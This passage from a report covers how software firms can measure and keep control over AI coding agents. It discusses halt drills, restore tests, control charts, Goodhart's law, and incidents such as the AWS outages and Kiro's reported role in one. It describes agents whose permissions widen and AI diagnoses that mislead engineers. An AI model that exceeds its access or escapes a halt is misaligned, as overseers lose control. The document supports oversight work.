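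Suppose 20 of 400 organizations lose control during the study. An indicator gives warning in 16 of those cases, but it also gives warning at 95 of the other 380 organizations. Only 16 of its 111 warnings, or 14%, come before a loss of control. A study that examined only the 20 failures would find that the indicator gave warning in 80% of cases and would miss the 95 false alarms.

Organizations will also respond to bad readings. If a firm slows down because it is catching far fewer planted faults, and so avoids a disaster, the warning will look false in the data even though it was useful. Researchers would therefore need to record every response. They could also show some indicators to only a random half of the organizations at first, and agree to alert any organization facing serious danger.

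Random assignment could also help establish causation. Few teams would now agree to work without AI, but some might accept a randomly assigned limit on how many agent-written changes they merge each week. This would show whether a faster pace weakens control, rather than just that firms with weaker control choose a faster pace.

Faros and DX could start with records they already have. For example, DX could compare organizations that began with similar failure rates and check whether those whose developers lost confidence in changes had higher failure rates two quarters later. It could look for the pattern in half of its customers and test it on the rest. That would be much cheaper than the full study, but it would still test for a warning of failed releases, not of lost control.

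## Checking that people can still explain, stop and undo changes

A firm can have few failed releases and still be losing control, because its people may no longer know the system well enough to step in when automation fails. Suppose AI agents at the invented shop repair almost every fault in the payment service for a year, and the incident charts look excellent. Then a fault appears that the agents can't repair, and the engineers on call can't repair it either because they haven't worked on the service for months. They lost that ability well before the fault appeared, but the failure rate didn't change when they lost it.

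### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft, long before AI agents. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. An operator then mostly watches, and takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

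Operators who only watch a plant get little of the practice they need. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

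People aren't good at monitoring automated systems, either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing failure by compensating for it, as Microsoft's automatic recovery did in the hours before its November outage.

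Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they so rarely get to intervene. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand. Software firms may be in the same position now, since many of the engineers who supervise agents learned by writing code themselves. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later led to accidents.

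Software differs from the plants Bainbridge described. Her operators were forgetting how to run a plant that stayed much the same. The invented firm changes its software 750 times a week, so even an engineer who forgot nothing would fall behind. But software engineers can practice on a copy of the system, and they can often reverse a mistake.

### Evidence that people understand less

The research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). In the previous six months, 81% had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem.

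Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The 35% is a manager's estimate of something few firms measure, with no comparable figure for human-written code. The 93% counts firms that had the problem at least once, so bad diagnoses could be as rare as one in a thousand. The leaders said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, but agents reduce the time spent writing code, so the gap doesn't show that debugging takes longer than before. The survey is reasonable evidence that firms release code they don't fully understand, but weak evidence that they do so more than they used to.

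A randomized trial gives better evidence about how people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

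Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

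These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The trial also tested people immediately after a short session with something new, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget systems they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss than chat assistants, because people using agents don't have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

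### Measuring whether people can explain the system

A firm can test its own people instead of relying on surveys. Six measures cover whether they can explain, stop and undo what is running:

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Share of critical systems that a named person can explain unaided | Question that person without AI, then check the answers on a copy of the system |
| Time to diagnose a failure | Time from the first alert until someone names the cause that later proves correct |
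| Share of incidents diagnosed only by AI | Count incidents where no person independently confirmed the cause |
| Time to halt all agents | In a drill, time from the alert to the last action by any agent |
| Share of changes that engineers can reverse | Try to reverse a random sample on a copy of the system |
| Last successful restore | Record when engineers last rebuilt a working service from backups |

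The best questions for the first measure are about what would happen in a particular case. An assessor at the invented shop might ask the engineer what the payment service does if the bank confirms the first charge after a second attempt has started. She may read the code, as she could in an emergency, but may not ask an AI system. The assessor then runs the same case on a copy of the service and compares the result with the engineer's answer.

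The firm-wide share can be high even when few people hold the knowledge. Suppose 17 of the shop's 20 critical systems each have at least one person who can explain them, so the share is 85%. If one engineer is the only person who can explain six of those 17, the share drops to 55% when she leaves. The firm should therefore also count the systems that at least two people can explain.

Asking people how confident they feel takes much less effort than testing their understanding. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that, in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Confidence is not the same as understanding, but it may be some guide to it, since the people who used AI in Shen and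 Tamkin's trial also rated their own learning lower. A fall in confidence, such as the one DX found, is therefore a reason to test understanding directly.

### Measuring diagnosis when AI takes the easy cases

Average diagnosis time can rise even if nobody has become worse at diagnosis. Suppose a team handles 40 routine incidents a month that take 20 minutes each to diagnose, and 5 hard ones that take 180 minutes each. The average is about 38 minutes. If AI takes over the routine incidents, the team's average rises to 180 minutes because only the hard ones are left. The firm should compare incidents of the same kind, or time people on similar planted faults.

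The average can also look too good if the firm leaves out incidents that nobody diagnosed. Engineers often end an incident by rolling back a release before anyone knows what was wrong with it, so the firm should also report the share of incidents that went undiagnosed.

Letting AI alone diagnose a large share of incidents may be harmless if many of them are trivial. The danger, which Bainbridge described and InfoQ (2026) calls the "Leftover Principle", is that people get less practice on routine incidents and then join the difficult ones late, after AI has been working on them. Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week might notice something odd that a newcomer would miss. These arguments from practitioners are plausible, but they aren't measurements.

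A firm can check whether people can still explain failures by giving someone the records from a few AI-diagnosed incidents, without the AI's answer. If the person finds the same cause, that is some evidence that both are right. If the person can't find any cause, the firm has discovered a gap in its knowledge while the service is working. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. In a software firm, people could diagnose every tenth minor incident first and use AI if they take too long. Customers would sometimes wait a little longer for a repair.

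### Measuring whether people can stop the agents

In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit and security, 56% didn't know how long their organization would take to halt an AI system in a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Another 32% said it could do so within 60 minutes. Only 12% said their organization had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. So at least 20% believed their organization could stop an AI system within an hour but didn't report having such a process.

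Some people who didn't know may have colleagues who do, since auditors rarely operate the systems themselves. A drill would settle the question. The clock should start at the alert rather than at the order to stop, because Carlucci and colleagues describe halts that come too late because people are waiting for sign-off. It should stop when the last agent action takes effect, according to the logs of the systems that agents can change. A control panel may show every agent as stopped while a job one of them scheduled is still waiting to run.

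If the invented firm's agents make 600 changes in a 40-hour week, they average 15 an hour. If stopping them takes 40 minutes, they make about 10 more changes in that time, and engineers then have to check those as well.

### Measuring whether people can undo changes

To estimate what share of its changes could be reversed, the firm can pick 30 recent ones at random, try to reverse each on a copy of the system with realistic data, and check that the service still works. If 24 reversals succeed, the estimate is 80%, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be between 63% and 90%. The number of rollbacks can't provide this estimate because it counts only the changes that engineers did reverse.

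Most changes are routine, so the firm should sample the high-risk ones separately. It should also test whether it can undo changes of different ages, because older ones can be harder to reverse, as Microsoft found with its July update. A successful test on a copy of the system doesn't show whether the firm can undo effects outside it, such as emails that customers have already read.

When engineers can't reverse a change, they may need to rebuild the service from backups. The best evidence that this will work is that someone recently restored the service and confirmed that the data was right. A recent backup isn't enough, because the file may be incomplete or the people on duty may not know how to use it. Agents shouldn't have permission to delete backups, because one mistake could then destroy both the data and its backups.

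Faster change also makes a restore test go out of date sooner. If the invented firm tests a restore every 12 weeks, the number of changes between tests has risen from 3,000 to 9,000. The number of changes since the last successful restore is therefore more informative than the date alone.

### When automation damages the tools for recovery

In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other firms, showed how recovery can fail even when engineers find the cause quickly. The outage, described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, began with a timing flaw in conventional automation, not with AI-written code.

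DynamoDB is an AWS database service that other systems find through DNS, the internet's address book. One program regularly wrote plans listing the addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up that deleted old plans, including the one now in use.

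This emptied DynamoDB's entry and left the automation unable to apply any further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The main steps, in Pacific time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the DNS entry as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes have repaired internal tools needed for recovery |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
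| 5:28 AM | New virtual servers begin to start again |
| 1:50 PM | The virtual server service, EC2, fully recovers |

Engineers found the source in 50 minutes, but the failure had also affected tools they needed for the repair. Customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours, so a firm that relied on complaints to measure the damage would have received fewer of them during that time.

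When AWS restored DynamoDB, the system that starts virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it managed, and it tried to reconnect to all of them. Each attempt took so long that it expired before it finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

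Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because of delays elsewhere in the network. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM. Being able to stop automation therefore matters for ordinary programs as well as AI agents, and it includes knowing which program or agent to stop.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and began building tests of how the server-starting system recovers. The longest part of the outage came after DynamoDB was back, so a drill that ended at that point would have missed it.

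### A recovery drill

The invented shop could run this drill on its payment service. A coordinator builds an isolated copy with made-up customers and simulated traffic. She adds a change that makes the service retry card charges too soon, then 200 ordinary changes, one of which depends on the faulty change. She also switches off the AI assistant and the main monitoring dashboard, since a real failure could disable both.

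Two engineers from the normal on-call rotation take part without knowing the date or the fault in advance. They do every step on the copy except halting the agents. They halt the firm's real agents, at a quiet time, because a halt on the copy would miss any agent that nobody had listed. The time limits are only examples.

| Step | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all agents | The last agent action comes within 10 minutes of the alert | An agent acts later, or nobody on duty can authorize the halt |
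| Find the cause | Within 60 minutes, the engineers name the faulty change and explain the double charges | They run out of time, or guess the change but can't explain it |
| Predict the effects of removing it | They identify the dependent change before they act | They discover it when something else breaks |
| Reverse the change | Double charges stop within 30 minutes and everything else works | Double charges continue, or the reversal causes another failure |
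| Restore the records | Every balance matches the coordinator's correct list | Any balance is wrong |
| Resume normal work | The service clears the waiting payments and the agents restart safely | The backlog overwhelms the service, or an agent repeats the faulty change |

The firm fails the drill if it fails any step, but the coordinator should help the engineers past a failed step so they can still practice the others. She should record what help she gave.

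The firm should base the time limits on how much harm it can tolerate. Suppose the fault would double-charge 30 customers an hour, and the firm can refund 60 customers in a day. The engineers then have two hours to halt the agents, find the cause and reverse the change. The example limits add up to 100 minutes, which is within the two hours.

A failed drill is more direct evidence than a rising failure rate because it shows that particular people couldn't recover from a particular fault, and it can do so before any customer is harmed. But it doesn't mean a disaster is coming, since the firm may never meet that fault. A pass is also limited evidence, especially if the same two engineers practice the same failure every quarter. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended training people in general strategies instead of fixed responses. The coordinator should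 therefore change the fault and the people each time.

### When AI helps people understand

AI can probably improve people's control of a system. An on-call engineer facing unfamiliar code at night may learn more from ten minutes with an AI system than from an hour of reading. Google's *AI in SRE* describes the company's work on AI agents that handle on-call duties and on tools that add context to alerts. Undo's *AI Can Debug Complex Systems* reports that AI diagnosed faults much faster and more accurately when it had a recording of what the program did, although Undo sells the recording tool.

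AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

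A firm can find out which effect it is getting by timing engineers on planted faults with and without AI. It should assign the engineers at random and use new faults of similar difficulty each time. The results at two hypothetical firms might look like this:

| Average time to the correct diagnosis | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the start | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Firm A after a year | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
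| Firm B after a year | 20 minutes | 150 minutes |

Both firms have halved their diagnosis time with AI, but Firm A has kept its own skills while Firm B now depends on its assistant. They should also record how often the AI's first diagnosis is wrong and how long people take to notice. A quick but wrong diagnosis can mislead engineers, and an average of only the successful diagnoses would leave that out.

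Firm B could reasonably object that engineers don't need to work without tools they use every day, such as a search engine. That position is acceptable if the assistant is accurate and keeps working when other systems fail. To test whether it keeps working, Firm B should run one drill with the assistant's usual network connection, login service and supplier all unavailable. If the assistant stops working, the firm has to plan for the 150-minute diagnosis time.

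## Setting alarm levels and deciding what follows

Measurements vary from week to week even when nothing important has changed. If the invented firm's true failure rate stayed at 5%, its 750 weekly changes would cause 37.5 failures on average, but about one week in three would have fewer than 32 or more than 43. If the alarm level is within this normal variation, engineers would look for causes that don't exist. If it is too high, customers could suffer for months before anyone investigates.

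The firm also has to decide in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses its alarm level. Otherwise, people will argue about the response while the failures continue.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the normal level of an indicator, measured over a period when the firm was satisfied with its control. For the failure rate, a sensible period is several months before agents arrived, excluding any week known to be unusual, such as one with a move to a new data center. Engineers should again count each failure in the week its change shipped.

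A short baseline gives an imprecise failure rate. If the firm made 5,000 changes over a 20-week baseline and 250 of them failed, the measured rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 5.6%.

The baseline should also stay fixed. Suppose the failure rate rises by one percentage point a year, and the firm resets its baseline each quarter to the previous quarter's rate. Each quarter looks only 0.25 points worse than the last, so no alarm sounds. After three years the rate is 8%, and the firm has 60 failures a week instead of 37.5.

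Separate baselines for routine, ordinary and high-risk changes would keep a shift in the mix of changes from looking like a shift in quality. But failure rates are noisier in smaller groups. If 20% of the firm's 100 weekly high-risk changes normally fail, the rate would have to exceed 32% in a single week to stand out clearly from chance.

### A control chart for the failure rate

That 32% comes from a control chart, a method that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. The chart plots the rate each week with a line on either side to mark the range that chance would normally produce. If *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of changes that week, then

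*upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

The square root is the standard deviation of the weekly rate, often written as sigma, so this is a "three-sigma" limit. *PCHART Statement*, a guide to the statistical software SAS, lists three as the default, but users can choose the probability of a false alarm instead.

With a 5% baseline and 750 changes, the standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points and the upper limit is about 7.4%, so 56 or more failures in a week would raise an alarm. With the 250 weekly changes the firm made before agents, the limit would have been 9.1%. A firm that kept its old limit after tripling its changes would miss increases in the failure rate that it now has enough data to detect.

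The chart is good at detecting large jumps. If the true rate rose to 10%, the firm would cross the limit in the first week about 99% of the time. But if it rose to 6%, the firm would take about 18 weeks on average to cross the limit, and would have about 135 more failures in that time than at the old rate.

The formula assumes that changes fail independently, and so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. In software, failures are often linked, because one faulty shared component can make ten changes fail together. If the weekly count normally has a standard deviation of 9 failures instead of the expected 6, chance alone would produce 56 or more failures about once in 44 weeks, instead of about once in 450. For data like this, Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability* recommends a Laney P′ chart, which adjusts the limits to match the observed variation.

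### Adding up small increases

Judging each week alone on a control chart discards useful information, because six slightly bad weeks in a row are much stronger evidence than one. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, a method that adds up the evidence over time.

To watch for a rise from 5% to 6%, the firm uses a reference number of 41, about halfway between the expected weekly counts of 37.5 and 45. Each week it adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts 41. If the total would fall below zero, the firm sets it to zero, so that a good spell doesn't hide a later problem. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, such as 25.

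| Week | Failures | Failure rate | Failures minus 41 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 6.1% | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 39 | 5.2% | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 48 | 6.4% | +7 | 10 |
| 4 | 44 | 5.9% | +3 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 6.7% | +9 | 22 |
| 6 | 47 | 6.3% | +6 | 28 |

The alarm sounds in week 6, although no single week came close to 7.4%.

Minitab's *Assistant Attribute Control Charts* compares alarm rules by the average number of samples each takes to signal. The table gives approximate averages for the invented firm.

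| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms at 5% | Time to detect a rise to 6% | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 failures in one week | 450 weeks | 18 weeks | 135 |
| Running total of 25 | 500 weeks | 7 weeks | 50 |
| Running total of 15 | 75 weeks | 4 weeks | 30 |

With the alarm at 25, the cumulative sum detects the rise in less than half the time the control chart takes, with no more false alarms. Lowering the level to 15 shortens detection by another three weeks but causes a false alarm about every year and a half. If the firm waits 14 days for each week's failures to surface, every detection time increases by two weeks.

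The cumulative sum is also more sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the true rate before agents was 5.5% instead of 5%, the running total would reach 25 about twice a year even if nothing had changed. The cumulative sum is slightly slower to catch a sudden disaster, so the firm should use both rules.

Every extra indicator adds false alarms. If a firm tracks 20 unrelated indicators, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, at least one will sound in about 18% of weeks. Engineers who see a false alarm every month or so will soon stop taking alarms seriously. A firm is better off with a few indicators that it will act on.

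Some indicators need no statistics. For example, a ratio of review load to capacity above 1 is a problem even if it has not risen. An unusually high failure rate shows only that something has changed, and whether the new rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the firm will tolerate.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have the more ambitious idea of detecting an approaching collapse from how a system recovers from small disturbances. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). A clear lake, for example, can absorb fertilizer from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn murky. As the lake nears that point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances such as a storm, a pattern called critical slowing down.

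A simple model shows why slower recovery also makes a system more variable. Suppose *x* is how far the system is from its normal state, and a share *a* of that distance remains after a week:

*x next week = a × x this week + a random shock*

If the shocks have variance *s²*, the variance of *x* is *s² / (1 − a²)*. When half of each disturbance remains after a week (*a* = 0.5), the variance is 1.3 times *s²*. When 90% remains (*a* = 0.9), it is 5.3 times *s²*, although the shocks are no larger. Successive readings also become more alike, because each one contains most of the previous one. A researcher can therefore look for slower recovery, rising variance, or a rising correlation between one reading and the next.

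The theory applies only if the system has a stable state that weakens and finally disappears at a tipping point, and if outside conditions push it there slowly compared with the time it takes to recover. The disturbances must also be small and stay about the same size, or variance will rise for other reasons. Researchers need long, consistent records with frequent measurements. A large enough shock can cause a collapse without slowing down beforehand, and a system can slow down without collapsing.

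A review queue recovers more slowly as its reviewers get busier. If a burst of changes adds 100 hours of work, a team with 50 spare hours a week clears it in two weeks, and a team with 10 spare hours takes ten. But the firm can see the same danger in its ratio of load to capacity, without the ecological theory. If busy reviewers start approving changes after a quick look, the queue will recover faster and the team will appear more resilient.

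Critical slowing down is unproven as a warning sign for organizations. Nobody has shown that a firm losing control of its software has the kind of tipping point the theory requires. The theory also assumes that conditions change gradually, but a new AI model can multiply the number of changes in days. Even with a year of weekly readings, an estimated correlation between successive weeks could easily be off by 0.2. Slower recovery from incidents is worth investigating for its own sake, but a firm shouldn't treat it as a forecast of collapse.

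### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator can also fail because people start trying to improve its reading. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A reviewer who is told to respond within four hours will do so, but even an honest reviewer may have to read less carefully to meet that deadline.

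| Target | Easy way to meet it | Figure that would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| First response to every change within four hours | Comment "looking at this now" | Planted faults that reviewers catch |
| Three comments on every review | Correct the spelling | Comments that led to a change in the code |
| No change open for more than a week | Close it and submit it again | Age since the first submission |
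| Fewer than ten incidents a month | Call some of them "planned maintenance" | Refunds and complaints |

The amount of AI that engineers use is another tempting target. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reports that Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026 to stress outcomes over choice of tools. *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company told engineers to avoid "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, and an engineer can use many of them without producing anything useful.

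A firm can reduce gaming of its alarm indicators by keeping them out of bonuses and rankings. It should also check each indicator against a second figure that wouldn't improve if staff took a shortcut to improve the first. However, removing a measure from the bonus scheme can have drawbacks, as BP found at its refinery in Texas City.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had relied on injury figures, which had been improving but are a poor measure of explosion risk. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what was happening to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

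| Indicator | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | "Best ever" rate, reported in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Process safety tasks closed on time | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Tasks from process safety incident investigations | Only 33% closed at the end of 2004 |

Even so, BP's executives used the injury rate to judge safety as a whole. They considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injuries had fallen, and managers' bonuses rose in a year when three workers died.

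Better statistics would not have solved this, because BP tracked the number of leaks without managing it. Leaks rose from about 8 a week to 12, an increase that a cumulative sum should have flagged within months. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" and a note that people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

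The refinery's process safety manager said that the rate of completed tasks had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. This complicates the usual advice about Goodhart's law, because the bonus may have encouraged useful work. It may also have only encouraged people to tick boxes, a risk that consultants identified at the refinery. A firm that drops a measure from its bonus scheme needs another way to get the work done.

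### Unread warnings at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had only 89 minutes of warning, while Texas City's managers had years. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release made Knight send millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers in the preceding days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that notified this function when an order was complete, and had not tested the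 function afterwards. So when the signal arrived, the server sent orders without stopping.

The first sign came at 8:01 AM, before the market opened, when an internal system began sending a group of Knight employees e-mails that named the router and the old function. It had sent 97 by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

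Senior staff at Knight noticed a huge position building up in one account after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

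Knight therefore had a measurement, a limit and people watching, but it had not specified who should act or what they should do. After a test-data error cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed only that error and did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to stop. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders entering its router with those leaving it. Only 212 customer orders had set off the millions that went to the market, so even a crude automatic limit would have stopped most of the damage. The invented firm's agents merge an average of 15 changes an hour. The firm could halt them automatically if they merged 100 in an hour, and let a person decide whether to restart them.

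### Error budgets

An error budget is a limit on failure, agreed in advance, together with a rule for what happens when a team exceeds it. Google's engineers popularized the idea. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of the time:

*30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes*

The team can release changes as it likes while some of the 43.2 minutes remain. Once it has used them all, it releases only repairs until the service has recovered enough of its budget. This rule settles in advance the usual argument between those who want new features and those who want a stable service.

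A budget accounts for the number of failures as well as the rate. Suppose each failure at the invented shop stops 10% of customers from checking out for two minutes, which counts as 0.2 minutes of full outage. Before agents, the shop had about 54 failures in 30 days and used 11 minutes of its budget. Now it has about 193 failures in the same period and uses 39 minutes, which leaves less than five minutes for anything worse.

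Error budgets are poor at detecting harm that doesn't interrupt the service. The payment service was fully available while it charged customers twice, so the shop would need a separate budget for incorrect charges. Error budgets also work poorly for rare disasters. Microsoft's November outage lasted 1,430 minutes, which would use up about 33 months of budget at a 99.9% availability target, and no firm would limit itself to repairs for that long. A budget is also a lagging indicator, like other failure counts.

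### Ways to slow down, and how they fail

When an alarm sounds, the firm should first take a small step that is easy to reverse, and then look for the cause. Which step is useful depends on the indicator.

If too many changes are waiting, the firm can cap the number open at once. At the invented firm, reviewers can finish about 62 careful reviews a day. By Little's law, a cap of 125 open changes would keep the average time open to about two days if reviewers keep up that pace. When the cap is reached, engineers have to help with reviews or wait to submit anything new. They may instead combine five changes into one, which makes review harder, or press colleagues to approve something quickly to free a place.

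The firm can also limit how much work agents submit. It should set the limit in hours of review, since one high-risk change needs as much checking as ten routine ones. If the limit applies only to agents' changes, engineers can get around it by submitting agent-written code under their own names. A single limit on all changes prevents this but delays people's urgent work, so the firm has to reserve some review hours for repairs.

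Narrower permissions limit what a faulty agent can do. In December 2025, an AWS tool that shows customers their spending failed. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, according to GeekWire. Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls" instead of AI, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agent can do damage only where it has access.

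Permissions tend to widen again because each refusal interrupts someone trying to finish a task. If agents have to ask for approval many times a day, people may start granting it without reading the requests. Narrow permissions also don't help when a reviewer approves a bad change and releases it through the normal process.

Freezing releases is the most drastic option, and it can create a backlog that causes problems later. If the invented firm froze releases for two weeks while agents kept working, 1,500 changes would be waiting at the end. Releasing them together at a 6% failure rate would cause about 90 failures, and engineers would have to work out which change caused each one. A freeze should therefore stop agents from adding new work, allow repairs, and end with small releases. As with any slowdown, failures from earlier changes may continue for weeks.

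Adding a second reviewer for safety uses up hours that are already short. If the invented firm required two full reviews of every change, its load would rise from 600 hours to 1,200 and its ratio from 2.4 to 4.8. Both reviewers would hurry, and each might rely on the other to be careful. A firm has time for a second review only if it limits them to a small share of its changes or makes fewer changes.

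### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may have tried something similar in March 2026, but press and company accounts conflict. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours.

The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, citing a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website. The newspaper also saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and Amazon removed that reference before the meeting, Roytburg writes.

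Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports the company's denial that senior engineers must sign off. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The sign-off rule is therefore unconfirmed, but there is some evidence that Amazon tightened its checks more generally. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that covers 335 critical systems and requires two reviews and written documentation before a change goes live. Such a rule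 could apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial.

A sign-off rule could easily overload senior staff. If the invented firm's 10 most senior engineers each had 5 hours a week for review and had to sign off on all 600 changes that agents make, they would have five minutes for each change. The rule would also have missed Amazon's wiki case if the engineer followed the advice without submitting a change for approval. Applying the rule only to critical systems, as the reported reset did, is more practical.

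### Who can slow things down

Stopping the agents should require less authority than restarting them. At the invented firm, any engineer on call should be able to halt them without asking permission. An hour's halt delays about 15 changes, which is a minor problem compared with charging customers twice. Restarting should require a second person who has seen evidence that the problem is under control.

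Longer restrictions need someone more senior, such as a head of reliability whose pay doesn't depend on how many features the firm ships. She should have a deputy to act when she is away. The chief executive could overrule her, but only in writing and with a review date. The written record makes it harder to leave the consequences to a successor. At Texas City, consultants found that managers could more easily put off maintenance spending because the consequences might come later, under someone else.

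The authority to call a halt will be useless if people are afraid to use it. An engineer who gets blamed for a halt that proved unnecessary will hesitate the next time, and so will everyone who heard about it. Managers should expect some unnecessary halts and worry if there are never any, because people may be afraid to call them.

The table shows a possible set of rules for the invented firm. The rule for planted faults is based on an assumed usual catch rate of 60%. At that rate, reviewers would catch 7 or fewer out of 20 by chance in only about one of every 50 quarters. The other levels come from the examples above, and a firm with different risks should choose its own.

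| Indicator | Alarm level | First action |
|---|---|---|
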